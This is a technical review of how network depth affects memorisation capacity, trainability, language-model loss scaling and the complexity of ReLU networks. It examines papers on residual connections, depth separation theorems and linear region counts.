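where c and C are constants. With a fixed parameter budget, the limit therefore grows roughly in proportion to depth. It follows that a network of L layers needs at least about n/(L log n) parameters to fit any labels on n inputs, which nearly matches the n/L that Vardi and colleagues achieved.

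The upper bound also depends on where the parameters are. Its more exact form replaces L with an average depth, which is close to L when most parameters are near the input and close to 1 when most are near the output. In a fully connected image classifier with many pixels, the first layer usually holds most of the parameters, so the average depth is close to L and adding layers raises the bound by almost the maximum amount.

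These results give no reason to expect that adding layers at a fixed budget makes a network less able to memorise, and if anything they suggest the opposite, at least when the weights are precise enough. But the bound concerns the best network of a given size, so it does not show how much a trained network stores. Its lower half also comes from a design that packs information into the weights, much like Vardi and colleagues' design.

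### The networks with 4.6 million parameters

In Szymanski and colleagues' depth experiment, the networks with about 4.6 million parameters all had at least one hidden layer, so the obstacle in the XOR problem did not apply to even the shallowest of them. With 6,912 input numbers and ten classes, a network without a hidden layer would have only 69,130 parameters.

To check with Bubeck and colleagues' theorem whether a single layer of about 664 units is wide enough, we need the number of dimensions that the images really occupy. The enlarged images started at 32 by 32 pixels, and standard methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, so the images span at most 3,072 dimensions. If the 45,000 training images are in general position in that smaller space, the number of units that suffices is

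4 × ⌈45,000 / 3,072⌉ = 4 × 15 = 60

The theorem is about a single output, but the same 60 units are enough for ten classes. They can produce the class number r, from 0 to 9, and the output layer can give class j the score 2jr − j², which is highest when j equals r. A similar theorem by Yun and colleagues, for networks that output exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, would require 99 units here. A layer of 664 units is more than six times as wide as either theorem requires.

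General position is a doubtful assumption for photographs, though. All images whose top-left pixel has equal red and green values, for example, lie on one hyperplane, so the condition would fail if more than 3,072 of the 45,000 images had a black, white or grey pixel there. Yun and colleagues point out that adding a little random noise to the inputs restores general position, but the theorem then applies to the altered images.

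Zhang and colleagues' small classifier is better evidence, because training found weights for its 512 hidden units that fit the real images perfectly. Its input was cropped, but a wider layer that receives the whole image can ignore the border, so the 664 units could compute nearly everything those 512 did. The main exception is the adjustment Zhang and colleagues made to each image for its own contrast, which a single layer cannot reproduce exactly.

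The result for two hidden layers does not require the images to be in general position. With 4.6 million parameters, each layer would have about 610 units. Yun and colleagues' condition for ReLU networks is that 4⌊d₁/4⌋⌊d₂/4⌋ is at least n, where d₁ and d₂ are the two widths, n is the number of images and the brackets mean rounding down. Here the left side is 4 × 152 × 152 = 92,416, about twice the number of images, so these networks could fit any labels on any 45,000 different images. If L in the depth experiment counts only hidden layers, this result applies to the networks with L = 2, and it is uncertain only whether those with L = 1 could fit the data. If L includes the output layer, the poorly fitting networks all had one hidden layer.

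A lack of units is unlikely to explain the poor fit, even if training cannot reach very large weights. The network that Bubeck and colleagues build from hyperplanes does have very large weights. When the inputs are n random points on a sphere in d dimensions with random labels, its total weight is at least of order n²/√d, while the minimum for any network is of order √n. But they also constructed a network that fits such data approximately, with close to the minimum total weight and, for a given accuracy, about n/d units up to logarithmic factors. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a network with one hidden layer and weights of limited size needs at least roughly n/d units to fit a substantial share of the data with a margin. With 3,072 input dimensions and n as the number of images, 664 units is about 45 times n/d.

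### What training can find

Researchers have proved much less about when gradient descent finds a perfect fit than about when one exists. Yun and colleagues note that several proofs that it finds one require layers whose width grows as n⁴, n⁶ or faster. For 45,000 images, n⁴ is about 4 × 10¹⁸ units. Bubeck and colleagues cite a better result by Amit Daniely, who showed that gradient descent can succeed with about n/d units, at least when both the inputs and the labels are random. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can find a perfect fit in networks with far fewer than n parameters.

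Yun and colleagues also studied training that starts close to weights that fit the data perfectly. If the distance is ε, the initial loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is of order ε², and stochastic gradient descent quickly reaches a nearby point where the loss is of order ε⁴. Training may still oscillate or diverge after that. Their theorem does not cover how training gets that close, and it excludes logistic loss, whose minimum no finite weights can reach. Finite weights also cannot reach the minimum of the softmax loss used in the depth experiment.

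Several choices in that experiment could have kept a shallow network from fitting its training data. The learning rate, for example, fell quickly and was below 2% of its initial value for the last 20 of the 200 passes. The learning rates for all 200 passes add up to the same total as about 54 passes at the initial rate. A network that learned slowly at first would therefore have had little chance to catch up.

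The scale of the images may also have mattered. Their pixel values ranged from −128 to 128, whereas Zhang and colleagues standardised each image. Adam typically changes each weight by up to about the learning rate in one step, and the learning rate started at 0.0001. For a unit with 6,912 inputs of size 50, such a step could change the weighted sum by as much as 35. Early training might then have been erratic, with few passes left once the steps were small enough for fine adjustments. Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and an initial learning rate of 0.01, so their success does not show that the Adam schedule would work.

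Another possible cause is the choice of checkpoint. The recorded training error comes from the pass with the lowest validation error, so a network with one hidden layer may have fit all the images in later passes. Training that network at several learning rates, each time until its training error stopped falling, would show which of these explanations is right.

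## Do more layers always reduce the error?

Adding layers can raise a network's training error, even though the deeper network could always do at least as well as the shallower one by having the extra layers copy their input. For example, in the network with two hidden units that solves the XOR problem, the hidden layer represents each input as two non-negative numbers, h₁ and h₂. If we add a second hidden layer whose two units compute ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(h₂), the network gives the same answers as before, because ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged.

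Any ReLU network can be made deeper without changing its output by adding layers that copy the output of an existing layer, if the added layers are at least as wide as the layer they copy. The lowest training error the deeper network can reach is therefore no higher than the shallower one's. If the deeper network still has a higher error after training, the cause is the training, not the network's expressivity. This guarantee doesn't hold at a fixed parameter budget, because the deeper network's layers are narrower.

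### The degradation experiments

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They counted every layer with weights, including the output layer. On CIFAR-10, a "plain" network, made by stacking layers, had higher training and test errors with 56 layers than with 20. With 110 layers, the error stayed above 60%. On ImageNet, a plain network with 34 layers had a higher training error than one with 18 throughout training.

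"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports that adding layers to an already deep network without shortcut connections can raise its training error, a problem it calls degradation. Overfitting cannot explain this, because it would lower the training error. The problem also remained after training for three times as many steps.

Their remedy was the residual connection, the kind of skip connection that ResNet101 uses. If the layers in a small block compute F(x) from an input x, the block outputs F(x) + x. The block copies its input when F is zero, and pushing F to zero should be easier than learning to copy through several nonlinear layers. The connections in the networks below add no parameters, so networks of the same depth have the same number of parameters with or without them. The figures are error rates on ImageNet's validation images.

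| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

With residual connections, the 34-layer network had a considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer network to a training error below 0.1%, but it did worse on new images than their 110-layer network.

### Gradients through many layers

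Vanishing gradients are the traditional explanation for why deep networks are hard to train. Gradient descent adjusts a weight in an early layer based on how a small change in that layer's output would affect the loss. The change passes through every later layer, so by the chain rule the gradient contains the product of those layers' slopes.

Suppose each layer has one unit and multiplies any small change by 0.9. After 50 layers, the change has shrunk to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its original size, so training barely moves the early weights. If each layer instead multiplies the change by 1.1, it grows 117-fold, and a training step may overshoot badly. In a real network the factors are matrices, which can shrink changes in some directions and amplify them in others.

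A residual connection adds 1 to each factor. If two successive blocks have slopes F₁′ and F₂′, a small change passes through them with the factor

(1 + F₁′)(1 + F₂′) = 1 + F₁′ + F₂′ + F₁′F₂′

The 1 on the right comes from the path that bypasses both blocks. If 25 blocks have a slope of 0.1 and another 25 have a slope of −0.1, the product is 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78. Without the residual connections, slopes of that size would shrink the change by a factor of 10⁵⁰. The product can still grow with the connections in place. If all 50 slopes were 0.1, it would again be 117.

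He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, tested this account on a 110-layer network with 54 blocks. Halving the signal on every shortcut connection reduced the 1 in the gradient to 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the network failed to train properly. When they also halved the blocks' outputs, the network trained, but its test error on CIFAR-10 was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unmodified network.

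They also replaced the connections with small convolutional layers. These layers could have learned to copy their input, so the new network could represent everything the old one could, and more. But its test error rose to 12.22%, and its training error was also higher, so the problem was in the training, as with the plain networks.

Even ordinary residual networks can perform worse when they are extremely deep. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) reports that the original design had a higher training loss on CIFAR images with 1,001 layers than with 164. In that design, a ReLU follows each addition, so the path around the blocks does not copy the signal exactly. After He and colleagues moved the ReLU inside the block, a 1,001-layer network reached a test error of 4.62% on CIFAR-10.

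Vanishing gradients probably do not explain the degradation in the 2015 experiments. Those plain networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of images, and He and colleagues checked that the gradients had not vanished. They suspected that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but did not establish the cause.

*All You Need is Beyond a Good Init* (2017) partly solved the problem in plain networks, which have no residual connections, by using orthonormal weights. An orthonormal matrix preserves the length of any vector it multiplies, and so does a product of many such matrices.

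Residual connections also help in simplified networks. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in plain networks and by 1.5 in residual ones. The 44-layer plain network trained only at a tenth of the learning rate used for the others, which may explain part of the gap because each network trained for a fixed number of passes through the data.

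Some theory supports the benefit. *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (Hardt and Ma, 2016) proves that linear residual networks of any depth have no spurious local optima, which are points where training could get stuck even though better weights exist. But linear networks can only compute linear functions, so the proof does not cover the networks in these experiments.

Szymanski and colleagues found that training error fell slightly with depth, so their networks were apparently too shallow to show degradation, where adding layers increases training error.

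### A network that only memorises

Training can be slow even when gradients are neither too small nor too large, if correcting the network's answer for one example makes its answers for others worse. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) studied this in a network that can only memorise. The network has to store 200 random numbers between −1 and 1, and its input is the same for all 200 examples.

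The examples differ only in their gates, which determine which units are on. In an ordinary ReLU network, the input sets the gates. Here, a coin toss sets the gate for each unit and example before training, and the gates stay fixed while the weights are trained.

Let d be the number of layers of weights, so the network has d − 1 hidden layers. A path from input to output is open for an example if all d − 1 gates along it are on. On average, a fraction s = (½)^(d−1) of the paths open for one example are also open for any other example. In a very wide network, s is also the overlap between the gradients of two examples, on a scale where each gradient's overlap with itself is 1. Each added layer halves s, so there is less interference between examples.

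The effect on training speed follows from the equation

de/dt = −Ke

where e lists the 200 errors and K is, up to a constant, the matrix of overlaps. An error pattern that is an eigenvector of K shrinks at a rate given by its eigenvalue. One eigenvalue is 1 + 199s, for the pattern in which all 200 errors are equal. The other 199 are 1 − s, and they govern how fast the network learns to give different examples different answers. The largest eigenvalue limits how big a training step can be, so what matters is the ratio between the two.

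| Layers of weights (d) | Overlap (s) | Largest eigenvalue | Other eigenvalues | Ratio of smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 25.9 | 0.875 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 2.55 | 0.992 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 1.10 | 0.9995 | 0.91 |

By this calculation, adding layers always helps, but each one helps less than the last. However, the calculation uses average overlaps, and in a network of limited width the actual overlaps scatter around the average. Lakshminarayanan and Singh bounded the variance by a quantity that grows with the cube of depth and is inversely proportional to width. The scatter produces some much smaller eigenvalues, and the corresponding error patterns take a long time to disappear. In their experiments, fitting was fastest at d = 8 when the layers had 25 units and at d = 12 when they had 500. Adding layers beyond these depths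 slowed fitting.

At width 25, some of the improvement over the shallowest network must come from added capacity, because a network with d = 2 has only 50 weights and cannot fit 200 arbitrary numbers. This argument does not apply at width 500. In ordinary networks, unlike this one, similar inputs switch on similar units, so their gradients probably overlap more.

Still, the example makes it more plausible that Szymanski and colleagues' deeper networks had a slightly lower training error only because they learned faster. The 200 numbers follow no pattern, so a deeper network that fits them sooner can't be doing so by learning concepts that generalise better.

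### Depth and loss in language models

Transformers also have residual connections, and large language models now stack dozens of layers. Researchers usually compare these models by their loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next.

This loss reflects both fit to the training data and generalisation. An image classifier sees the same photographs many times, so its training error measures how well it has fitted them. A language model that goes through its training text once predicts each passage before training on it, so even its training loss is in effect a loss on new text. If a deeper model has a lower loss, it may have fitted the earlier text more closely, or what it learned from that text may carry over better, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the loss alone.

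Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to isolate the contribution of depth. They proposed that a model's loss is

L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L₀

where m is the width, ℓ the number of transformer layers and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, because text is not fully predictable. The other c's and α's are constants to fit.

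They fitted the formula to 203 data points from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind had trained in 2022 to find the best balance between model size and data. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula's predictions differed from the actual losses by 0.4% on average, and were equally accurate on points held out from the fit. When they left the first and last layers out of the count, the depth exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2.

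The depth term is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, but the exponent is less certain than the good fit suggests. Liu and colleagues left out the 40 points with the highest loss, most of them from early in training, and chose that cutoff partly by looking at the uncertainty in the depth exponent. Resampling the remaining data gave an exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02, a far narrower range than the ± 0.3 from the original fit. Wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper, which makes the effects of width and depth hard to separate.

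If the number of layers doubles while the width and data stay the same, an exponent of 1.2 means that the depth term falls to 2^(−1.2), or 44%, of its previous value (uncertainty range 35% to 54%). The rest of the loss does not change. For a model with a loss of 2.80, of which 0.10 came from the depth term, doubling the layers would lower the loss to about 2.74. Doubling them again would lower the loss by about 0.025, less than half as much as the first doubling.

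At a fixed parameter budget, doubling the number of layers means dividing the width by about √2. The width term then rises by 40% while the depth term falls by 56%. The total loss falls only if the depth term started at more than about 0.7 times the width term. Otherwise the deeper model has a higher loss, even though the formula contains no penalty for depth.

### Composition, refinement or averaging?

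Liu and colleagues consider three ways in which a language model might use its layers.

- **Composition.** Each layer builds more abstract features from those of the previous layer. A deeper model can then represent things that a shallower one cannot, and simple inputs should need fewer layers.
- **Smooth refinement.** The layers move the representation along a smooth path in small steps. More layers mean smaller steps and a more accurate path.
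- **Averaging.** Many layers make similar, imperfect estimates of the same change, and their errors partly cancel.

To tell these apart, they measured how far each layer rotates a token's representation. In Pythia-410m, an openly available research model with 24 layers, the middle layers rotated the representations of 99.6% of tokens by small, fairly even amounts, roughly 26 degrees per layer. The other 0.4% of tokens, mostly the first ones in a document, hardly changed in these layers. The first and last layers made much larger changes. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers made smaller changes, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. If extra layers mainly performed composition, one would expect simple tokens to stop changing early and deeper models to add new kinds of steps.

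The depth exponent helps to distinguish averaging from smooth refinement. Under averaging, each of ℓ layers contributes an error of about 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they add up to √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ, and since the loss grows with the square of the error, it falls as 1/ℓ. Under smooth refinement, a well-trained layer makes an error of about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they add up to 1/ℓ^1.5, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

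Liu and colleagues checked these predictions by training small residual networks of 6 to 48 blocks to imitate one with 128. The exponent approached 3 when the larger network's blocks were all identical, which produces a smooth path, but it stayed near 1, as in the language models, when those blocks had independent random weights. They concluded that most layers of a language model probably work by averaging.

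That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. In the smooth case, the exponent was also near 1 early in training, and it stayed there when the targets were sharply peaked and training had not converged. An exponent of 1 in a language model could therefore come from smooth refinement with incomplete training. The paper also cites evidence that successive layers in language models change the representation in nearly unrelated directions, but the directions were far from aligned even in the small networks that followed a smooth path. The paper allows for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers have different roles and averaging happens within each group.

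If averaging is the main effect, a deeper model would compute much the same things as a shallower one, only more accurately. That would count against the idea that extra layers give a model better concepts.

### How many layers do language models put to use?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B as it processed maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on the processing of later tokens. The second-half layers still mattered for predicting the current token, so they seem to make mostly independent adjustments to a prediction that is already partly formed.

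They also found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems. They then fitted linear maps from the layers of a smaller Qwen model to those of a deeper one that was trained separately. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle layers of each model. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers. Even so, across 132 openly available models, deeper ones generally performed better, and depth remained a significant predictor after they controlled for other measures of scale.

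*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the analysis to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 28 to 64 layers. It estimated the share of layers that a model uses to build up features before it switches to refining its prediction. This share stayed roughly constant as models grew, and it changed little after training for long step-by-step reasoning or between simple language tasks and competition mathematics.

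The share depends heavily on the measure, however. One measure locates the point where layers stop removing information from the representation and start strengthening what is there, usually 56% to 75% of the way through the network. Another decodes a prediction from each layer and identifies the first layer whose five most likely tokens overlap sufficiently with the final five, which is 86% to 97% of the way through. A third, based on the difference between the intermediate and final probabilities, puts the switch in one small model at layer 20 on one task and at layer 1 on another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. None of these percentages measures the share of layers that could be removed without loss.

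### Is there a depth beyond which loss rises?

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) argue that each width has a critical depth beyond which extra layers raise a transformer's loss, and that models such as GPT-3, with 96 layers, far exceed it. They trained 30 models with 2 to 80 layers, but a width of 512 was the only one at which they added layers beyond the proposed critical depth, about 15, without changing the width.

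| Layers at width 512 | Parameters (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.0 | 3.543 |
| 12 | 89.6 | 3.473 |
| 16 | 102.2 | 3.435 |
| 24 | 127.4 | 3.468 |
| 32 | 152.6 | 3.441 |

The loss rises by 0.033 between 16 and 24 layers, but at 32 layers it is almost back to its lowest value. Each model was trained only once, and all used the same random seed and learning rate, so we do not know how much the losses would vary between runs. The two-layer results suggest that this variation matters, because increasing the width from 1,024 to 1,536 raised the loss by 0.016, although the paper states that greater width steadily lowers it. The deeper models may also have needed a different learning rate.

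Their explanation is that gradients shrink exponentially as they propagate back to the early layers, despite the residual connections. But their derivation only gives an upper limit on the gradient, and that limit grows with distance from the output, so it does not imply that gradients shrink. They did measure shrinking gradients in their models, but they took the measurements after 1,000 training steps, when the learning rate was still warming up.

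Among the larger models, the extremely deep ones did clearly worse. At about a billion parameters, 80 layers of width 1,024 gave a loss of 2.978, compared with 2.821 for 24 layers of width 1,792. At about seven billion, the loss was 0.12 higher with 64 layers than with 32. But in all these comparisons the deeper model was also narrower, and Liu and colleagues' formula predicts the same kind of result from the reduced width alone.

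The results for the larger models also contradict the proposed limit. Fahim and Karim advise never using more layers than about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width, which is about 20 for these models, but their best models with three and seven billion parameters have 40 and 32 layers respectively. The paper gives conflicting parameter counts for the two seven-billion-parameter models, so it is unclear which is larger. The results support balancing depth and width at a given budget, but they do not establish that adding layers at a fixed width makes a language model worse.

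## How much complexity can extra layers add?

With suitable weights, each extra layer can double the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network's function. With random weights, a line through the input space crosses far fewer pieces, roughly one per unit, whether the network is deep or shallow. Training doesn't change that number much, even when the network has to memorise random labels.

### Folding an interval

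The standard example of exponential growth is the tent map, a function of one number x between 0 and 1 that takes two ReLU units:

m(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. This folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length, so x and 1 − x give the same output.

A second layer with the same weights folds the result again. It adds bends where m(x) = ½, at x = ¼ and x = ¾. With the first layer's bend at ½, the graph now has three bends and four linear pieces. The third layer adds four more bends, at ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞. After k layers the graph is a sawtooth with 2^k pieces, and the network uses only 2k units.

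With one hidden layer, where each unit adds at most one bend, 2^k pieces require at least 2^k − 1 units.

| Folds (k) | Linear pieces | Units when stacked in k layers | Minimum units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

With ten folds, the deep network has 61 parameters and the shallow one has at least 3,070. Every fold is the same, so a looped model could store just one fold, with seven parameters, and run it ten times.

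According to NYU Tandon's course notes *The role of depth* (2022), the sum of two functions with s and t linear pieces has at most s + t pieces, but feeding one function into the other can produce as many as s × t. Widening a layer adds functions together, whereas adding a layer feeds one into another.

### What shallow networks cannot approximate

Telgarsky (2016) showed in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that a shallow network with too few pieces cannot come close to the sawtooth. He did this by counting how often each function crosses the height ½.

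The sawtooth with ten folds crosses ½ once in each of its 1,024 pieces. This divides the inputs into 1,025 intervals on which it is alternately below and above ½. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 pieces, each of which crosses ½ at most once, so it has at most 202 such intervals. Many of its intervals must then span several teeth of the sawtooth, and it can't be on the correct side for all of them. By Telgarsky's lemma, it is on the wrong side throughout at least

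½ × (1 − 2 × 202 / 1,025) ≈ 30%

of the sawtooth's intervals. Random guessing would get about half wrong.

His main theorem extends this to shallower networks with several layers. For every whole number k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, while a network with 20 layers or fewer would need more than a million units. But for k up to 12, the deep network has more than 2^k units, so the theorem shows no saving. As *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the function varies along only one input coordinate, so the advantage of depth does not depend on having many inputs.

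Folding lets a deep network represent some very regular patterns with many repetitions, but the theorem does not mean that the network can memorise exponentially more arbitrary labels. The sawtooth correctly labels about 2^(k³) points whose labels alternate, which is a simple rule. Telgarsky also proved that networks of this size and depth fail on most random labellings of only about k⁹ points.

Training may not produce those patterns either. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that standard learning algorithms cannot learn functions like Telgarsky's, even with a network deep enough to represent them.

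### One extra hidden layer in many dimensions

Telgarsky's function oscillates extremely fast, and his theorem compares networks with very different depths. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that a single extra hidden layer can make an exponential difference for a less extreme function, if it has many inputs. For every sufficiently large number of inputs d, they constructed a function g and a probability distribution over inputs with two properties:

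- A network with two hidden layers can compute g with a width of order d^(19/4).
- Any network with one hidden layer has an average squared error above a fixed constant, unless its width is exponential in d.

They count the output layer, so they call these networks "3-layer" and "2-layer".

The function g depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin, so a network with two hidden layers can easily approximate it. The first layer can approximate the square of each input number, and the sum of these squares is the squared distance. The second layer can then apply almost any function of one variable to the sum.

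In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit's output changes along only one direction. The proof uses Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves of different frequencies and directions. Once the shallow network's function is weighted by the input distribution, its waves all lie in narrow tubes, one for each unit. The waves in g include many with high frequencies, spread evenly over all directions. In high dimensions, the tubes cover only a tiny share of these directions unless there are exponentially many units.

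The result holds for ReLU, sigmoid and most other common units, however large the shallow network's weights are. But Eldan and Shamir chose the input distribution to make the proof work, and the theorem's constants are unspecified. The width that suffices for two hidden layers is small only in a theoretical sense. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, d^(19/4) is almost 4 × 10¹⁶. We therefore can't conclude from the theorem whether an image classifier benefits from a second hidden layer.

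Proving similar results for deeper networks is difficult. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) considers functions that are easy to compute and do not change too steeply. A proof that six-layer networks of moderate size cannot approximate one of these functions would also establish new limits on a type of logic circuit. Proving such limits is hard because of an obstacle in complexity theory called the natural-proofs barrier. The lack of such theorems for deeper networks is therefore only weak evidence that further layers don't help.

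### How many linear regions do networks have?

In two or more dimensions, a ReLU network's linear pieces are regions instead of intervals. If a network has two inputs and a single hidden layer of 96 units, each unit divides the plane along a straight line, which creates at most 4,657 regions in total.

Now suppose the units form three layers of 32. The first layer's lines create at most 529 regions. Within each one, the second layer's units are linear functions of the input, so they can divide it into up to 529 smaller regions, and the third layer can do the same again. This gives an upper limit of 529³, or about 148 million. Some choices of weights come fairly close. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) describes a lower bound on the maximum by Guido Montúfar, which for L layers of width n and n₀ inputs is of order

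(n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀) × n^(n₀)

Here this is about 67 million, up to a constant factor.

Typical networks are far below the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that when the weights and biases are random, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. A unit creates a new boundary wherever its weighted sum crosses zero. If the sum changes at a moderate rate and the bias is random, this happens only a few times along the segment. In the tent-map network, each unit in the tenth layer that bends the function does so at 512 inputs, because the earlier layers make its weighted sum swing steeply back and forth, crossing zero on every swing.

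That arrangement is fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared.

*Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) gives a more exact count for networks with one input. As the layers become very wide, the expected number of bends along the whole number line approaches the number of hidden units. Each unit in the first layer creates exactly one bend, and each unit in a later layer creates one on average. A very wide random network would therefore need about 1,023 units to produce as many pieces as the ten-fold sawtooth, however those units were divided into layers.

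Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions as networks trained from random weights on MNIST, reaching a test accuracy of 95% to 98%. The number of regions along a line fell slightly at first and then recovered, but stayed within a small factor of the number of units throughout. They speculate that the regions expand while the network learns shared patterns and shrink again as it fits individual images.

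### Does memorisation create more regions?

Memorisation seems most likely to push a network towards its maximum complexity, because fitting arbitrary labels requires the function to change often. Hanin and Rolnick tested this in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), using networks with three hidden layers of 32 units each.

In one experiment, a network had to learn random yes-or-no labels for random points in a plane. It began with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, the number that theory predicts for any arrangement of 96 units. The count rose during training, and rose further when there was more to memorise, up to the point where the task was too hard and training failed. With 5,000 points, the count stayed within a small multiple of its initial value at every learning rate tested, far below the upper limit of about 148 million.

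They also trained the same design on MNIST with some labels randomised. Networks that had to memorise more random labels had slightly more regions along a line, but the number stayed close to 96.

These results suggest that networks memorise without using the exponential growth in regions that depth allows. The theory is less certain for trained networks than for random ones, because it assumes that the units' slopes stay moderate and their biases do not become too concentrated, which training does not guarantee. The experiments also used small networks and counted regions only along lines or in planes. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* notes that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of the experiments.

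For image classifiers, depth increases the theoretical maximum number of regions less than the tent map suggests. One hidden layer of M units can already reach the limit of 2^M on-off combinations if the inputs have at least M dimensions. Szymanski and colleagues' images can span far more than 664 dimensions, so 664 units in one hidden layer could create 2^664 regions, and rearranging the units into more layers could not increase that number. At most 45,000 of those regions could contain a training image.

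### Does depth stretch the input?

Another way to measure complexity is to move the input along a curve and find the length of the path the output traces. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) call this the trajectory length in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*. In the tent-map network, each fold doubles the trajectory length, so ten folds turn an interval of length 1 into a path of length 1,024.

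Raghu and colleagues reported that the expected length also grows exponentially with depth in random networks. For ReLU networks, they proved a lower bound that depends on the scale of the weights, σ. With wide layers and the usual He initialisation (σ = √2), the bound grows by a factor of about 1.41 per layer, or 32 over ten layers.

Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) found in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* that this part of the result was wrong because the published bound omitted a factor of 2. Raghu and colleagues confirmed the mistake. The correct bound is multiplied by about 0.71 at each layer and falls to 3% of its starting value after ten layers, so it does not imply that the length grows.

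Hanin and colleagues then calculated the expected length itself. With He initialisation and equal numbers of inputs and outputs, a curve of length 1 becomes a curve of expected length

C × exp(−(5/8) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …))

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers and C is a constant slightly below 1. For ten hidden layers of width 100, the exponential is 0.94. For 50 layers of width 20, it is 0.21. Adding layers therefore shortens the curve, especially when they are narrow.

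The length of the output curve grows exponentially with depth if the weights are large. In a network with ten hidden layers and an output layer, multiplying all the weights by 1.5 and scaling the biases to match makes the curve 1.5¹¹, or about 86, times longer. Every output grows by the same factor, so the linear regions and predicted classes stay the same, and the function is no more complex in any sense that matters for classification.

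Raghu and colleagues studied networks of tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, and networks of a piecewise linear version of those units. They found that the number of switches between linear pieces or saturated states along a curve of inputs grew exponentially with depth, at a rate that depended on the scale of the weights.

### Which functions do random networks compute?

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied how a network's design affects the complexity of the function it computes when its weights are random. They evaluated fully connected networks with two inputs and one output on a 64 by 64 grid. This produced a greyscale image of each function, and they measured its complexity in three ways.

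- **Frequency.** They broke the image down into waves and took the average frequency, giving stronger waves more weight. A function that varies slowly gets a low score.
- **Polynomial order.** They did the same with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves.
- **Compressibility.** They rounded the outputs to ten levels and applied a standard compression algorithm. The score is the size of the dictionary of repeated patterns that the algorithm builds.

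The three measures were closely correlated, and ReLU networks almost always computed functions that were simple by all of them. Adding layers, changing the width or using larger weights made no difference.

Part of the explanation is that doubling a ReLU unit's weights and bias only doubles its output, and all three measures ignore the overall size of the output. A tanh unit instead changes from a gentle slope to an abrupt step as its weights grow. In networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, complexity rose only slightly.

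Other components also affect complexity. Residual connections kept it low at every depth and for every type of unit tested, probably because the signal can bypass the nonlinear layers. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying the outputs of units together, as some gating and attention mechanisms do, made complexity increase with depth even in ReLU networks.

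Teney and colleagues found similar effects in untrained versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They generated 100 tokens from each of 1,000 randomly initialised models and measured how compressible the sequences were. Replacing GELU with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine units made them more complex, and adding layers magnified the differences.

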